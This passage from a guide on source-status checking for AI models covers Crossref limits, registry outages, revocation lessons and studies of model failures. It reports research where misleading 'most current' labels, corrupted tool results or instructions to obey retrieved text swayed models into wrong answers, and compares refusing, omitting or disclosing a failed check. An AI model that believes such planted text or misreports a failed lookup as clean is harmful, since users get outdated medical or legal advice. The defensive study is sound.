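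3. Confirm where each text came from, using the address and identifier rather than what the text says about itself.
4. Take the status from the body with the power to set it. Look for evidence separately if the user also wants to know whether something is safe or true.
5. If a conflict remains, report both texts with their dates and say who could settle it, such as a pharmacist or the regulator.

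The third step guards against pages altered or written to mislead. Models are easy to fool in this way. In research that Shah and colleagues summarise, AI agents accepted corrupted tool results more than a third of the time for every tool tested, and rarely warned the user. Other work they cite found that models relied too heavily on false legal sources that looked authoritative, and that larger models appear more susceptible. Ranking sources by authority could make this worse if the software treats a page as official based on the page's own text. Plain lookups against a fixed list of addresses avoid much of the problem because the program reads only specified fields.

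When two sources conflict, choosing the more alarming one isn't always the cautious choice, because a warning can put people off a treatment that would help them. This is the FDA's main argument about hormone therapy.

### An official page that experts dispute

Trusting the official body is a good rule for status, but the hormone labels show its limits. In its February announcement, the FDA says randomised studies found fewer deaths and fractures among women who started treatment within ten years of menopause. Only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, a small fraction of those the agency thinks could benefit. The original warnings relied partly on data from older patients, because the studies linking the drugs to dementia enrolled women aged 65 to 79. If the risks are lower for women in their fifties, a prominent warning addressed to everyone could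 mislead most of the people who read it.

Critics object to both the process and the result. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, told The Guardian that women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers need clear information about risk, and that broad label changes could obscure the harms. According to EconoTimes, The Guardian also reported that the FDA convened no advisory committee for the changes, and that officials said supporting evidence could come later. Some groups take a middle position. In the title of a statement listed by Consultant360, the Society for Women's Health Research celebrates the removal but cautions against removing all the warnings. SafeMedication's *New FDA Guidance on Hormone Replacement Therapy (HRT)* (2025) tells patients that the change doesn't mean the drugs are risk-free, and that their own risk depends on age, health history, the product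 and how long they take it.

The Medical Letter and The Guardian disagree even about the process. The Medical Letter says that the changes followed an analysis by an FDA advisory committee. Both may be referring to a panel of invited experts that the FDA held in July 2025, which was not a formal advisory committee. An assistant that repeated either version without checking could mislead the user about how much outside review took place.

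As with the disputed glyphosate retraction, an assistant should report the official status without treating it as settling the science. It should tell a woman using one of the nine products that the FDA has moved the breast cancer warning out of the box but kept it elsewhere in the label, and that some experts think this makes the risk too easy to miss. If she has had breast cancer, the experts' concern matters more than the date of the change, and the assistant should urge her to talk to her doctor before starting or continuing treatment.

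Official records can also cover less than the user needs to know. In September 2026, CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* reported that some patients and doctors wanted the FDA to declare a shortage, because its database didn't match what they saw at pharmacies. The health department replied in October that manufacturers were making twice as many patches as a year earlier, and that it knew of no imminent nationwide shortage, though it acknowledged local problems. Both accounts can be true, because the database covers national supply. A patient who asks whether she can get her patches needs to know whether her own pharmacy has them.

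## Delay, request limits and outages

An assistant can check a registry by sending a live query to its server or by searching a local copy that the assistant's operator downloaded earlier. A live query returns the registry's newest record of an item, but it keeps the user waiting longer, counts towards a request limit and sometimes fails. A local copy responds almost instantly and works when the registry is down, but it lacks any changes made since the download.

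### Crossref's request limits

Anyone can query Crossref's records without signing up, but Crossref limits how fast each user can send requests. Crossref's *Access and authentication* listed the following limits in July 2026.

| User | Single records per second | Lists of records per second | Requests open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives an email address | 10 | 3 | 3 |
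| Pays for Metadata Plus | 150 (all requests) | 150 (all requests) | No limit |

A lookup by DOI returns a single record. A search by title returns a list of possible matches, so the lower limits apply.

If an answer cites 20 papers and the software has their DOIs, the lookups take about 4 seconds at these rates for an anonymous user and 2 seconds for one who gives an email address. If the software has only titles, they take about 20 and 7 seconds.

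The real wait can be longer, because the limit on open requests may take effect first. If each reply takes a second, an anonymous user can send only one request a second, so 20 DOIs take 20 seconds, or about 7 for a user who gives an email address. Replies that slow are plausible. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote on ImperialViolet (2012) that a similar live check of website certificates took about 0.3 seconds at the median but nearly a second on average. The average was so far above the median because a minority of replies were very slow, so an assistant needs a limit on how long it waits.

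The user also waits longer if the model requests each lookup through a separate tool call, because the model has to write every request and read every result. Software that extracts the DOIs from a draft and looks them up itself avoids this extra wait.

For a large service, the request limits matter more than the delay. A million answers a day with five references each require 5 million lookups, or about 58 a second on average. That is almost six times the higher free limit. Spreading the work over several machines doesn't get around that limit, because Crossref now also counts requests by email address, as Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains. The paid tier could handle the average load, but not a peak of three times the average.

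Crossref advises users to save (cache) each reply and reuse it. This could help a lot because many answers cite the same papers. But to stay under 10 requests a second, the service would have to answer at least 83 percent of its lookups from saved replies. Saved replies also go out of date, just as a local copy does. At this scale it is simpler to download the whole Retraction Watch file, which is free, and check every reference against it.

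### How much a local copy misses

Crossref updates the Retraction Watch file around 23:00 UTC each working day, according to its *Changes to delivery of Retraction Watch metadata*. If a service downloads the file right after each update, its copy is at most 24 hours old midweek but 72 hours old by Monday evening.

The number of retractions missing from the copy depends on how fast new ones appear. The database held more than 55,000 retractions on 22 February 2025, by Retraction Watch's count, and over 64,000 on 18 April 2026. It grew by about 9,000 in 300 working days, or 30 per working day, though some were older retractions that staff entered late.

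Immediately after a refresh, the copy matches the registry. Just before the next one, it lacks everything added in the whole interval. If changes arrive steadily, the average is half of that:

> average number of missing changes = changes per day × days between refreshes ÷ 2

The table applies this to 30 retractions per working day. The last column estimates how many of the large service's 5 million daily lookups would be for papers whose retractions are missing, if it cited papers at random from Crossref's nearly 180 million records.

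| Refresh | Missing on average | Missing just before a refresh | Lookups affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every working day | 15 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Weekly | 75 | 150 | 2 |
| Monthly | 315 | 630 | 9 |
| Yearly | 3,900 | 7,800 | 108 |

Retractions arrive unevenly, and assistants don't cite papers at random. *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026, about as many as all journals normally retract in four days. An assistant for researchers in that field could encounter several of them in one afternoon. But even if the service's papers were a hundred times as likely as average to be newly retracted, a daily refresh would miss only about 40 cases in 5 million lookups.

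The delay before a retraction enters the registry is probably a bigger problem, and downloading the file every hour would not shorten it. In April 2026, Retraction Watch said its total for 2025 would probably rise as staff finished entering that year's retractions by hand. Some retractions had therefore been waiting for more than three months. If the average wait were 20 working days (a hypothetical figure), about 600 retractions would be missing from the registry at any time, compared with 15 missing because of the daily refresh.

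A live query to Crossref could find some of them, as with the Elsevier paper that Zotero showed as normal, because Crossref also returns retractions that publishers report directly. A live query therefore helps mainly by adding this second source, and much less by being a few hours more current.

A service can also keep a local copy of Crossref's records, though this takes more work. The complete set is 208 gigabytes compressed, according to Crossref's *2026 public data file now available* (2026). The free version appears once a year, and paying subscribers get a new one every month. Between releases, the service can request lists of changed records. Crossref (2026) recommends waiting 24 hours before collecting them, because a publisher's update can take a few hours to reach the query system.

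Assistants could make fewer live queries by checking every reference against the Retraction Watch file and querying live only for the papers that matter most to an answer. Sending 1 percent of the 5 million daily lookups to Crossref would mean 50,000 queries a day, or about 0.6 a second, well within the free limits.

### Outages and incomplete replies in 2026

In March 2026, Crossref's *Hit refresh* reported that its query service had been available more than 99.94 percent of the time since December. Over a year, that rate would allow about five hours of downtime. The outages Crossref reported later in the year were mostly short. On 23 June the free service went down twice after one user sent a very large number of requests and tried various ways around the limits, according to Crossref's *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026). Other free users had problems for about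 two days. The paid service also went down for 36 minutes on 5 October, according to a notice copied in Pingoru's *Crossref Outage History*, an independent log.

An assistant can also lose access to the primary source while the registry works normally. On 17 March 2026, a surge of traffic overwhelmed the system that turns DOIs into web addresses, and DOI links didn't lead to papers for about three hours. Publishers also couldn't submit new records during the outage, so any retraction they tried to register that morning arrived late (Crossref, *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026*, 2026).

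Outages are at least easy to detect. Several other faults left the service running but returned old or incomplete data, and availability figures don't count these:

- During planned maintenance on 7 January, records stayed available, but Crossref's *7 January* (2025) warned that the Retraction Watch data might not. For up to two hours, a retracted paper could have looked normal.
- From 29 April, the service stopped adding new records. Crossref first reported this on 2 May and fixed it two days later, according to Crossref's *REST API Indexing Stalled since April 29th. Impacts on downstream services* (2026).
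- On 29 May, updates to several fields ran late, including the Retraction Watch retractions. Crossref's *Degraded service on REST API* (2026) reports a fix within hours.
- On 7 and 8 July, list queries sometimes left out matching records, according to Crossref's *Degraded performance in the REST API public and polite pools* (2026). A program that collected new retractions as a list could have missed some, and its local copy would then have lacked them even after the fault ended.

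Pingoru's log shows an open Crossref incident during almost a quarter of all hours in May and June. This makes the service look much worse than it was, because the incident of 29 May alone stayed open for a week while Crossref monitored its fix. Crossref's status page lists no incidents between 30 October and 13 November.

An assistant's operator can't rely on the status page to spot such faults, since the page didn't report the April one for three days. A better safeguard is to look up a few known retractions every hour, including some from the past week and some that only Retraction Watch has reported. If any lookup misses the retraction, the software should treat results that show no retraction as unreliable until the test succeeds again.

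Local copies can also be incomplete or out of date. Crossref's *Failures downloading the 2026 public data file via Academic Torrents* (2026) reports that downloads of the free file of all Crossref records kept stalling for several days in March. The April copy for paying subscribers initially lacked one or two days of data because of the fault that began on 29 April. When a download fails, the old copy usually keeps working, so nobody may notice that it is getting older. The software should record the date of its copy and alert someone if it is more than about four days old, which allows for a weekend and one public holiday.

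### What the traffic costs registries

Registries pay for the servers that handle free queries, and demand is growing. Crossref's *Rebalancing our REST API traffic* reported 1.8 billion requests a month in June 2024, up from 600 million five years earlier. At the time, each internet address could send 50 requests a second, but Crossref admitted it couldn't support that rate if everyone used it. It cut the limits on 1 December 2025, after periods when it couldn't keep the service available to everyone. Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* estimated the cuts would affect about 40 users a week, which suggests a very small group was causing much of the strain.

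Crossref's totals don't all agree. The announcement of the new limits mentions about 1 billion requests a month, while *Hit refresh* gives 2 billion a few months later. If the higher figure is right, the service with a million answers a day would add 7.5 percent to Crossref's traffic by looking up every reference live, and a dozen such services would nearly double it.

Some of the wider growth in automated traffic comes from AI. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a measurement by the security company Human Security that traffic from AI scrapers rose 597 percent during 2025. A representative of Akamai, another security company, told Digiday that more programs were fetching pages in real time to answer users' questions. Both companies sell protection against bots, and their data don't cover registries separately. But the registry Crossref had an hour's outage on 17 April, which its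 *Main website down between 05:46 UTC and 06:47 UTC* (2026) attributes to a surge of bot traffic.

If assistants sent a live query for every reference, they could slow down or crash a service that publishers, libraries and researchers also depend on. A shared file that each AI company downloads once a day puts far less load on the registry. Companies that need live queries at high volume can pay for Metadata Plus, which also helps to fund the free service.

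### Lessons from website certificates

Browser makers faced the same choice between live queries and downloaded lists, and moved to lists. A website's certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Its issuer can revoke it before it expires, for example if someone steals the site's secret key. For years, many browsers checked for revocation with a live query through a system called OCSP.

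Browser makers had to decide what to do when a certificate status check got no reply. Langley explained the options in a later post on ImperialViolet (2014). A browser can "hard-fail" and reject the certificate, but then a fault at the issuer can make working websites unreachable. It can also "soft-fail", which means accepting the certificate and loading the page, as every browser did by 2014.

That made the check almost useless against the people it was meant to stop. An attacker who can intercept a user's connection and pose as a website can usually block the query too, so the browser loads the fake page. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome dropped live checks for most certificates and switched to a downloaded list. The drawback, according to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, is that Chrome's list contains only the revocations that Google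 considers most important.

More than a decade after Langley's first post, Ivan Ristić (2025) reached a similar verdict on live checks, writing in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that they were "not making anyone more secure". By then Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of certificates, had decided to end its service for them. Let's Encrypt's *Replacing OCSP with CRLs* cites the considerable resources the service consumed each year. According to daily.dev's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, the service handled 340 billion requests a month at its peak. That is 170 times Crossref's higher figure. Let's Encrypt switched it off on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists that browser makers and others can download. Firefox also uses a downloaded list, called CRLite, which zhullyb (2025) discusses in *How's Mozilla CRLite Going Now*.

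The argument for downloaded lists also applies to assistants, but the argument against soft-fail is much weaker for them because nobody normally tries to stop an assistant from learning that a journal has retracted a paper. If 0.06 percent of lookups fail at random, the assistant still catches nearly all the retractions it would otherwise have caught. An assistant can also say in its answer that a check failed, which is easier for the user to act on than a browser's choice between loading a page and blocking it.

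### What to do when a lookup fails

The software can usually try something else before it treats a check as failed. Crossref returns error code 429 when a user exceeds its limits, and advises waiting briefly, then sending requests more slowly. If a second attempt also fails, the software can search its local copy and tell the user that copy's date.

An assistant must also keep errors separate from clean results. A timeout, a 429 or a 403 (blocked user) gives no information about the paper. During the October outage, paying customers with valid keys received a 401 (access denied). A program that looks only for the word "retraction" in the reply would not find it in any of these cases and could report the paper as sound.

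If every attempt fails, the assistant can answer without mentioning the failure, answer and say that the check failed, or refuse to answer. Refusing withholds many more good answers than bad ones. At a lookup failure rate of 0.06 percent, about 600 of a million daily answers would lack a check. If all 600 concerned drug doses and 2 percent were out of date, as in the earlier dosing example, refusing would prevent 12 outdated answers and withhold 588 current ones. Some of those 588 people would guess the dose or look it up in a less reliable source.

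For most questions where a change could matter, the assistant should answer and say what it couldn't check. With the vinegar trial, it might say, "I couldn't reach the retraction database, so I don't know whether this trial has been retracted." Saying "I found no retraction" would be misleading, because it implies that the search worked. For a drug dose, the assistant should also link to the current label or suggest asking a pharmacist. It doesn't need to mention the failed check when answering a casual question, such as why cats purr.

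Refusing to answer makes sense when the user asks only about status. If someone asks whether a journal has retracted a paper and the lookup fails, the assistant shouldn't answer from memory, which misses most retractions. It also shouldn't answer a compliance question that depends on the exact wording of a rule if it can't open the current text, but it can still explain what the rule covers and where to find it.

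### What a query reveals

Every live query shows the registry what someone is looking up. Crossref logs each user's internet address and the content of the request, according to its *REST API pools*. It recommends anonymous access for people with privacy concerns, but anonymous users can request single records at only half the rate. Crossref uses email addresses only to contact users about their requests or changes to the service, and doesn't pass them on.

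In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025), Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for ending live certificate checks. Each query revealed to the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. heise's *Schedule published* notes that some issuers were government bodies, which could have used the queries to log people's browsing quite accurately.

A status check can be just as revealing. If an app on someone's phone looks up the label of an HIV drug, the registry's logs could link that drug to the person's IP address. When the assistant company's server sends the query, the registry logs only the server's address, and one user's lookup is mixed with everyone else's. This protects people less when the server belongs to a small organisation. For example, a drug company that runs its own assistant could reveal a research project through a week of lookups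 about one molecule.

The content of a query also affects the user's privacy. A DOI reveals only which paper the assistant is checking, but a search built from the user's own words may include a diagnosis or an unpublished idea. The software should send the identifier when it has one, and otherwise only the paper's title, authors, journal and year. If the assistant uses a local copy, the registry can tell that someone downloaded the file, but not which entries they read. The assistant's operator can still see the user's question.

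## Whether a status notice changes the model's answer

A successful lookup helps the user only if the model uses the result correctly. The model can keep relying on the outdated source, or it can drop a conclusion that other evidence still supports. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured these mistakes, mostly by giving short artificial tasks to open-weight models.

### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

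For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. They give the example of beta blockers, which doctors once prescribed routinely after heart attacks, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. For each question, the team wrote two short documents based on dated official sources, one supporting the old answer and the other supporting the current one.

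Their main measure is the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturns:

> overturned answers = questions the model gets right alone but wrong with the outdated document ÷ all questions it gets right alone

If a model answers 60 of the 87 medical questions correctly without any document, and the outdated documents make 20 of those answers wrong, the rate is 20 of 60, or 33 percent. The rate excludes the other 27 questions to separate the harm done by the documents from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

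The team tested two small models on the medical questions with different wording around the same outdated recommendation.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B, answers overturned | Qwen2.5 7B, answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The document and its year | 30% | 37% |
| The same document, labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| The document and its year, with an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
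| The "most current" label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

The instruction told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that repeated the old recommendation was following the instruction, so the lower figures of 30 and 37 percent are better measures of misplaced trust. The higher figures still matter because developers who want a model to rely on retrieved documents may write similar instructions. Even without the instruction, the false "most current" label made Qwen's answers much worse, which is a good reason to take a document's status from a registry and not from its heading.

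With the instruction, four open models lost 66 to 91 percent of their correct answers in medicine, 20 to 62 percent in law, 41 to 54 percent in platform policy and 17 to 35 percent in software. Larger models did no better overall. In medicine, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91 percent, compared with 66 percent for the 8B version.

GPT-5.5 answered 92 to 100 percent of the questions correctly by itself, depending on the field. But when given one outdated document, apparently with the same instruction, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It changed a much smaller share in the other fields: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Those samples are small, but the results make it unsafe to apply the medical rate to other subjects.

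When the team supplied the current medical document instead, each of six open models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions.

Asking the model to judge a document's status first is not a reliable fix. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 of the outdated documents "uncertain". Despite Llama's labels, the outdated documents overturned 35 of the 53 answers it had right. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so Llama did not see its own label when it answered.

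### Dates and validity boundaries

The documents in that test carried a year, yet the models did not discount the older ones. Ahmed and colleagues examined why, using 50 changes in guidance for which official sources showed exactly when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave four models each old document twice, setting the question first on a date when the guidance still applied and then on a date after it had ended. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one.

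They measured the result as an applicability gap:

> applicability gap = share of old answers while the guidance applied − share of old answers after it stopped applying

If a model chooses the old answer for 90 percent of the earlier dates and 80 percent of the later ones, its score is the difference, 0.10. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the date would score 0.

One version of the prompt gave only the document's date and the date of the question. Two others added a validity boundary (a statement of when the guidance stopped applying), either in a sentence or in a small table.

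| Model | Gap with dates only | Gap with boundary in a sentence | Gap with boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, and in 47 to 50 when given an explicit boundary.

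The models did poorly with dates alone partly because they lacked information. A recommendation from 2015 may still be correct in 2026, and the two dates don't show whether anyone has replaced it, so the model would have to remember the change. An assistant therefore can't use a publication date in place of a registry lookup. A boundary supplies the missing fact, and the model then only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly and the small ones often got wrong. Software could do the comparison and tell the model that the guidance no longer applies, although the experiment did not test that wording.

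The team also tested whether the date information caused the switch. They took two prompts that differed only in the date of the question and copied the model's internal activity at that date from one prompt into the other. In Qwen2.5 72B, this shifted the preference between the two answers by 23.08 logits (the raw scores from which a model picks its output), almost exactly as much as changing the date itself. In Llama 3.1 70B, the shift was 7.82. Copying the activity at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. The parts of the models involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models don't seem to have a special mechanism for outdated evidence. The test helps explain how the models switch correctly, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because it used 20 questions per model on which that model already switched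 correctly.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Another option is to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. An ordinary search picks the document closest in meaning to the question, which may well be an old one. Their re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, also considered the date:

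> score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. When the dates were correct, the re-ranker cut the rate of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. The largest drop was from 64 to 54 percent, and the smallest could be due to chance. In all four tests, more than half of the answers were still wrong after re-ranking.

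The benefit also depended on accurate dates. Without dates, scores on three of the four tests improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document. Registries do contain wrong dates. For example, Crossref dated the retraction of the Elsevier paper to the day the paper was published.

In an easier test, where the current document had accurate date information and a simple rule preferred newer text, overturned answers fell from 16 of 66 to zero for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to zero for a Claude model. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the filter selects the current document.

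A status check improves on sorting by date because it can exclude a replaced document while keeping an old one that is still in force. The software shouldn't exclude a replaced document when the user asks about it or about an earlier period, as with a 2023 tax return. In those cases the model needs both the old text and the period when it applies.

### Giving up conclusions that still stand

When a journal retracts a paper, a model should stop using it, but other evidence may support the same conclusion. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters could recognize when a conclusion still had other support.

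In the simplest task, the model must choose among three candidates by picking whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5 and B has priority. The model picks B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and repeat the question. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In a matching version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change when B loses priority.

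Llama 3.1 8B got the first question right 99.7 percent of the time, and every other model got it right every time. After the withdrawal, the models kept the justified answer in only 46.7 percent of cases on average, but changed an unjustified answer to the right one in 93.1 percent.

| Model | Kept a justified answer | Kept it with brief reasoning | Changed an unjustified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
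| Qwen3 32B | 97.8% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 93.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 9.0% | 92.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 13.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2% | 60.6% | 98.9% |
| **Average** | **46.7%** | **74.5%** | **93.1%** |

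The average describes few of these models well, because some hardly ever kept the answer and others nearly always did. Size explains only part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 14B. A high score in the last column does not necessarily show that a model reassessed the candidates. A model that always moved to the better of the other two would score 100 percent there and zero in the first column, and OLMo 3 7B came close to that pattern.

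The written explanations suggest how this happens. In one case the scores were 701 for U, 774 for X and 837 for S, and the researchers withdrew S's priority. Gemma 3 27B correctly stated that the highest score should now decide, but then wrote that "X has the highest score at 774". It left out S, which had lost its priority but still had the highest score. A doctor would make a similar mistake by ruling out a drug because a journal had retracted one trial of it.

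Park and colleagues found a similar weakness on two sets of logic problems, where the models kept 30.9 and 28.6 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same. On a third task, tracking where people had moved, they kept 64.5 percent and were slightly worse at changing answers. These results are harder to interpret because the models also got many of the original questions wrong. On one logic problem, two Qwen3 models answered "false" when the remaining facts left the statement undecided. An assistant makes the same error if it treats a retraction as proof that the finding is false.

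The researchers tried three ways to reduce the overreaction:

- **Reasoning.** Asking for a brief explanation before the answer raised the share of justified answers kept in the candidate task from 46.7 to 74.5 percent. Correct changes barely fell, from 93.1 to 91.8 percent.
- **Instructions.** Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence helped by 3.2 percentage points on average across the four tasks. A general reminder to answer accurately helped by 1.4 points.
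- **Fine-tuning.** Further training of the same five models on examples of a task raised the share of justified answers they kept on that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points on average. Training on the candidate task alone raised it on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points, and Llama 3.1 8B got 10.8 points worse on one of them.

The weak transfer suggests that the models learned more about each puzzle's pattern than about reassessing evidence in general. Giving an assistant time to reason looks more useful than adding another line to its prompt.

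### Three trials, one retracted

Suppose an assistant cites three trials to support the claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and a status check then finds that a journal has retracted the third. The table shows three hypothetical sets of results, in millimetres of mercury. For simplicity, each trial has a standard error of 2, so the pooled estimate is the plain average and its 95 percent interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 × 2 ÷ √(number of trials).

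| Reductions in the three trials (retracted trial last) | Average of all three | Average of the remaining two | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, **12** | 7.0 (4.7 to 9.3) | 4.5 (1.7 to 7.3) | It still appears to work, but the effect is smaller |
| 0, 3, **12** | 5.0 (2.7 to 7.3) | 1.5 (−1.3 to 4.3) | The remaining trials don't show clearly whether it works |
| 4, 5, **5** (second copy of the trial before it) | 4.7 (2.4 to 6.9) | 4.5 (1.7 to 7.3) | The estimate is almost unchanged, but there were only ever two trials |

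The retraction notice could look the same in the first two rows, so the model also needs the results of the other trials to revise the answer. In the first row, dropping the claim would be an overreaction, but repeating the figure of 7 would still rely on the retracted trial.

Real reviews can change more sharply. In one example from Xu and colleagues' study, a review pooled four trials of whether ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, help patients walk further. The estimate favoured the drugs, but its interval was wide enough to include substantial harm. Without the two retracted trials, the estimate and its whole interval favoured the placebo.

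Their data also show why overreaction matters. About four-fifths of the meta-analyses they recalculated kept their direction and statistical significance without the retracted trials. On that mix of cases, a model that behaved like the average model in the candidate task would reach the right conclusion 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 46.7 + 0.2 × 93.1). A model that ignored every retraction would be right 80 percent of the time. With brief reasoning, the average model would reach 78 percent. Qwen3 32B would reach 98 percent even without reasoning.

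These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has shown that models treat trials the way they treat candidates and scores. They also make ignoring retractions look better than it is, because a conclusion can keep its direction while the size of the effect changes a lot. Conclusions based on only three trials are also more fragile than most. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 studies as for those of 20 or more. If only 60 percent of conclusions survived, the average model would be right 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a model that ignored the notices. A check can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model handles the result.

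### Newer models and real medical guidance

Neither of the two main studies used real retraction notices. The documents in the first contained short recommendations, and the second told the model to withdraw a statement. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT gave very low ratings to two real notices that Thelwall's team submitted by accident, which is slight evidence that real notices get a strong reaction. It doesn't show how ChatGPT would have treated a conclusion that several other papers also supported.

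Models often recognised a change in guidance without fully applying it in a test that used more realistic material and some newer models. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the updated evidence for 1,709 changes in clinical guidelines. GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the new guidance. The study did not test whether models overreact to a retraction.

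| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The last column is strict, because an answer can fail for a minor omission. But when two clinicians reviewed a sample chosen to include many problem cases, they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect in the candidate task but fully applied fewer than two-thirds of these changes, so success on a simple puzzle is weak evidence of success with a real guideline.

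In the mistakes Zeng and colleagues analysed, Qwen3 4B often left out a condition, stated the recommendation too strongly or weakly, or applied it to the wrong patients. When new guidance replaced old guidance, the model recognised 94.5 percent of the changes but fully applied only 41.1 percent. Telling it to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent. The share that fully applied the change rose by less than a percentage point, which could be chance.

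Given the newer models' results, current assistants are unlikely to overlook most changes they are shown directly. It is more plausible that they leave out part of a change, so they should receive more than a one-word status.

### What a status record should contain

A registry usually returns the status, the date of the change and sometimes a reason. The experiments suggest adding several fields before the record reaches the model. For the vinegar trial, the full record could look like this.

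| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Apple cider vinegar trial, DOI 10.1136/bmjnph-2023-000823 |
| Status on the date that matters to the user | Retracted |
| Type and scope of the change | Retraction of the whole paper |
| Date and effect | 23 September 2025; don't use the findings as evidence for any period |
| Reason | Statisticians could not replicate the analyses and found multiple errors |
| Replacement | None from the journal |
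| Affected claim | Vinegar causes a loss of 6 to 8 kilograms in 12 weeks |
| Remaining evidence | Pooled trials without this one suggest a loss of about 1 kilogram |
| Source of the status | The journal's retraction notice, with the date of the lookup |

The date needs an explanation because it means something different for a paper than for a rule. A repealed tax rule is still the right answer for the years when it applied, so its record should give the first and last of those dates. The vinegar trial had errors from the start. If its record gave September 2025 as the date the results stopped being valid, a model might accept them for a question about 2024.

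The type and scope of a change matter most in law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models on seven relations between legal acts, including full or partial repeal, correction of an earlier text, and extension of a rule that would otherwise expire. A record with only the word "amended" would omit differences that could reverse the answer. For a partial change, the record should identify the affected clause.

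The reason for a retraction helps determine whether the model should discard the evidence. In Gracia's sample of retracted papers in AI training data, 27 percent of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, 22 percent a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review, and 10 percent duplicate publication. Automatically removing retracted papers can change conclusions even when the data weren't the problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, removing trials retracted for reasons unrelated to their data reversed the direction of 8.0 percent of meta-analyses, while removing those retracted for data problems reversed 8.5 percent.

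If the old guidance has a replacement, the record should include the replacement's relevant text, not just a link. The models in the first study nearly always followed a current document once they had it, whereas a notice that only withdraws the old guidance leaves the model to supply the current guidance from memory.

A status notice should name the affected claim explicitly because models are poor at working out indirect consequences. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long conversations in which new information undermined an earlier fact without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg and then asks for a commuting plan. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 percent of the questions right. These changes concerned users' lives rather than documents, but a retracted trial can undermine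 a meta-analysis in the same indirect way.

*PACMI* (2026) describes a memory system that records which sources each stored conclusion depends on. When a source changes, the system can mark the dependent conclusions as invalid and still keep them as history. It answered more accurately than the best competing system on 100 test cases, but the test supplied the links between sources and conclusions, which an assistant would have to work out itself.

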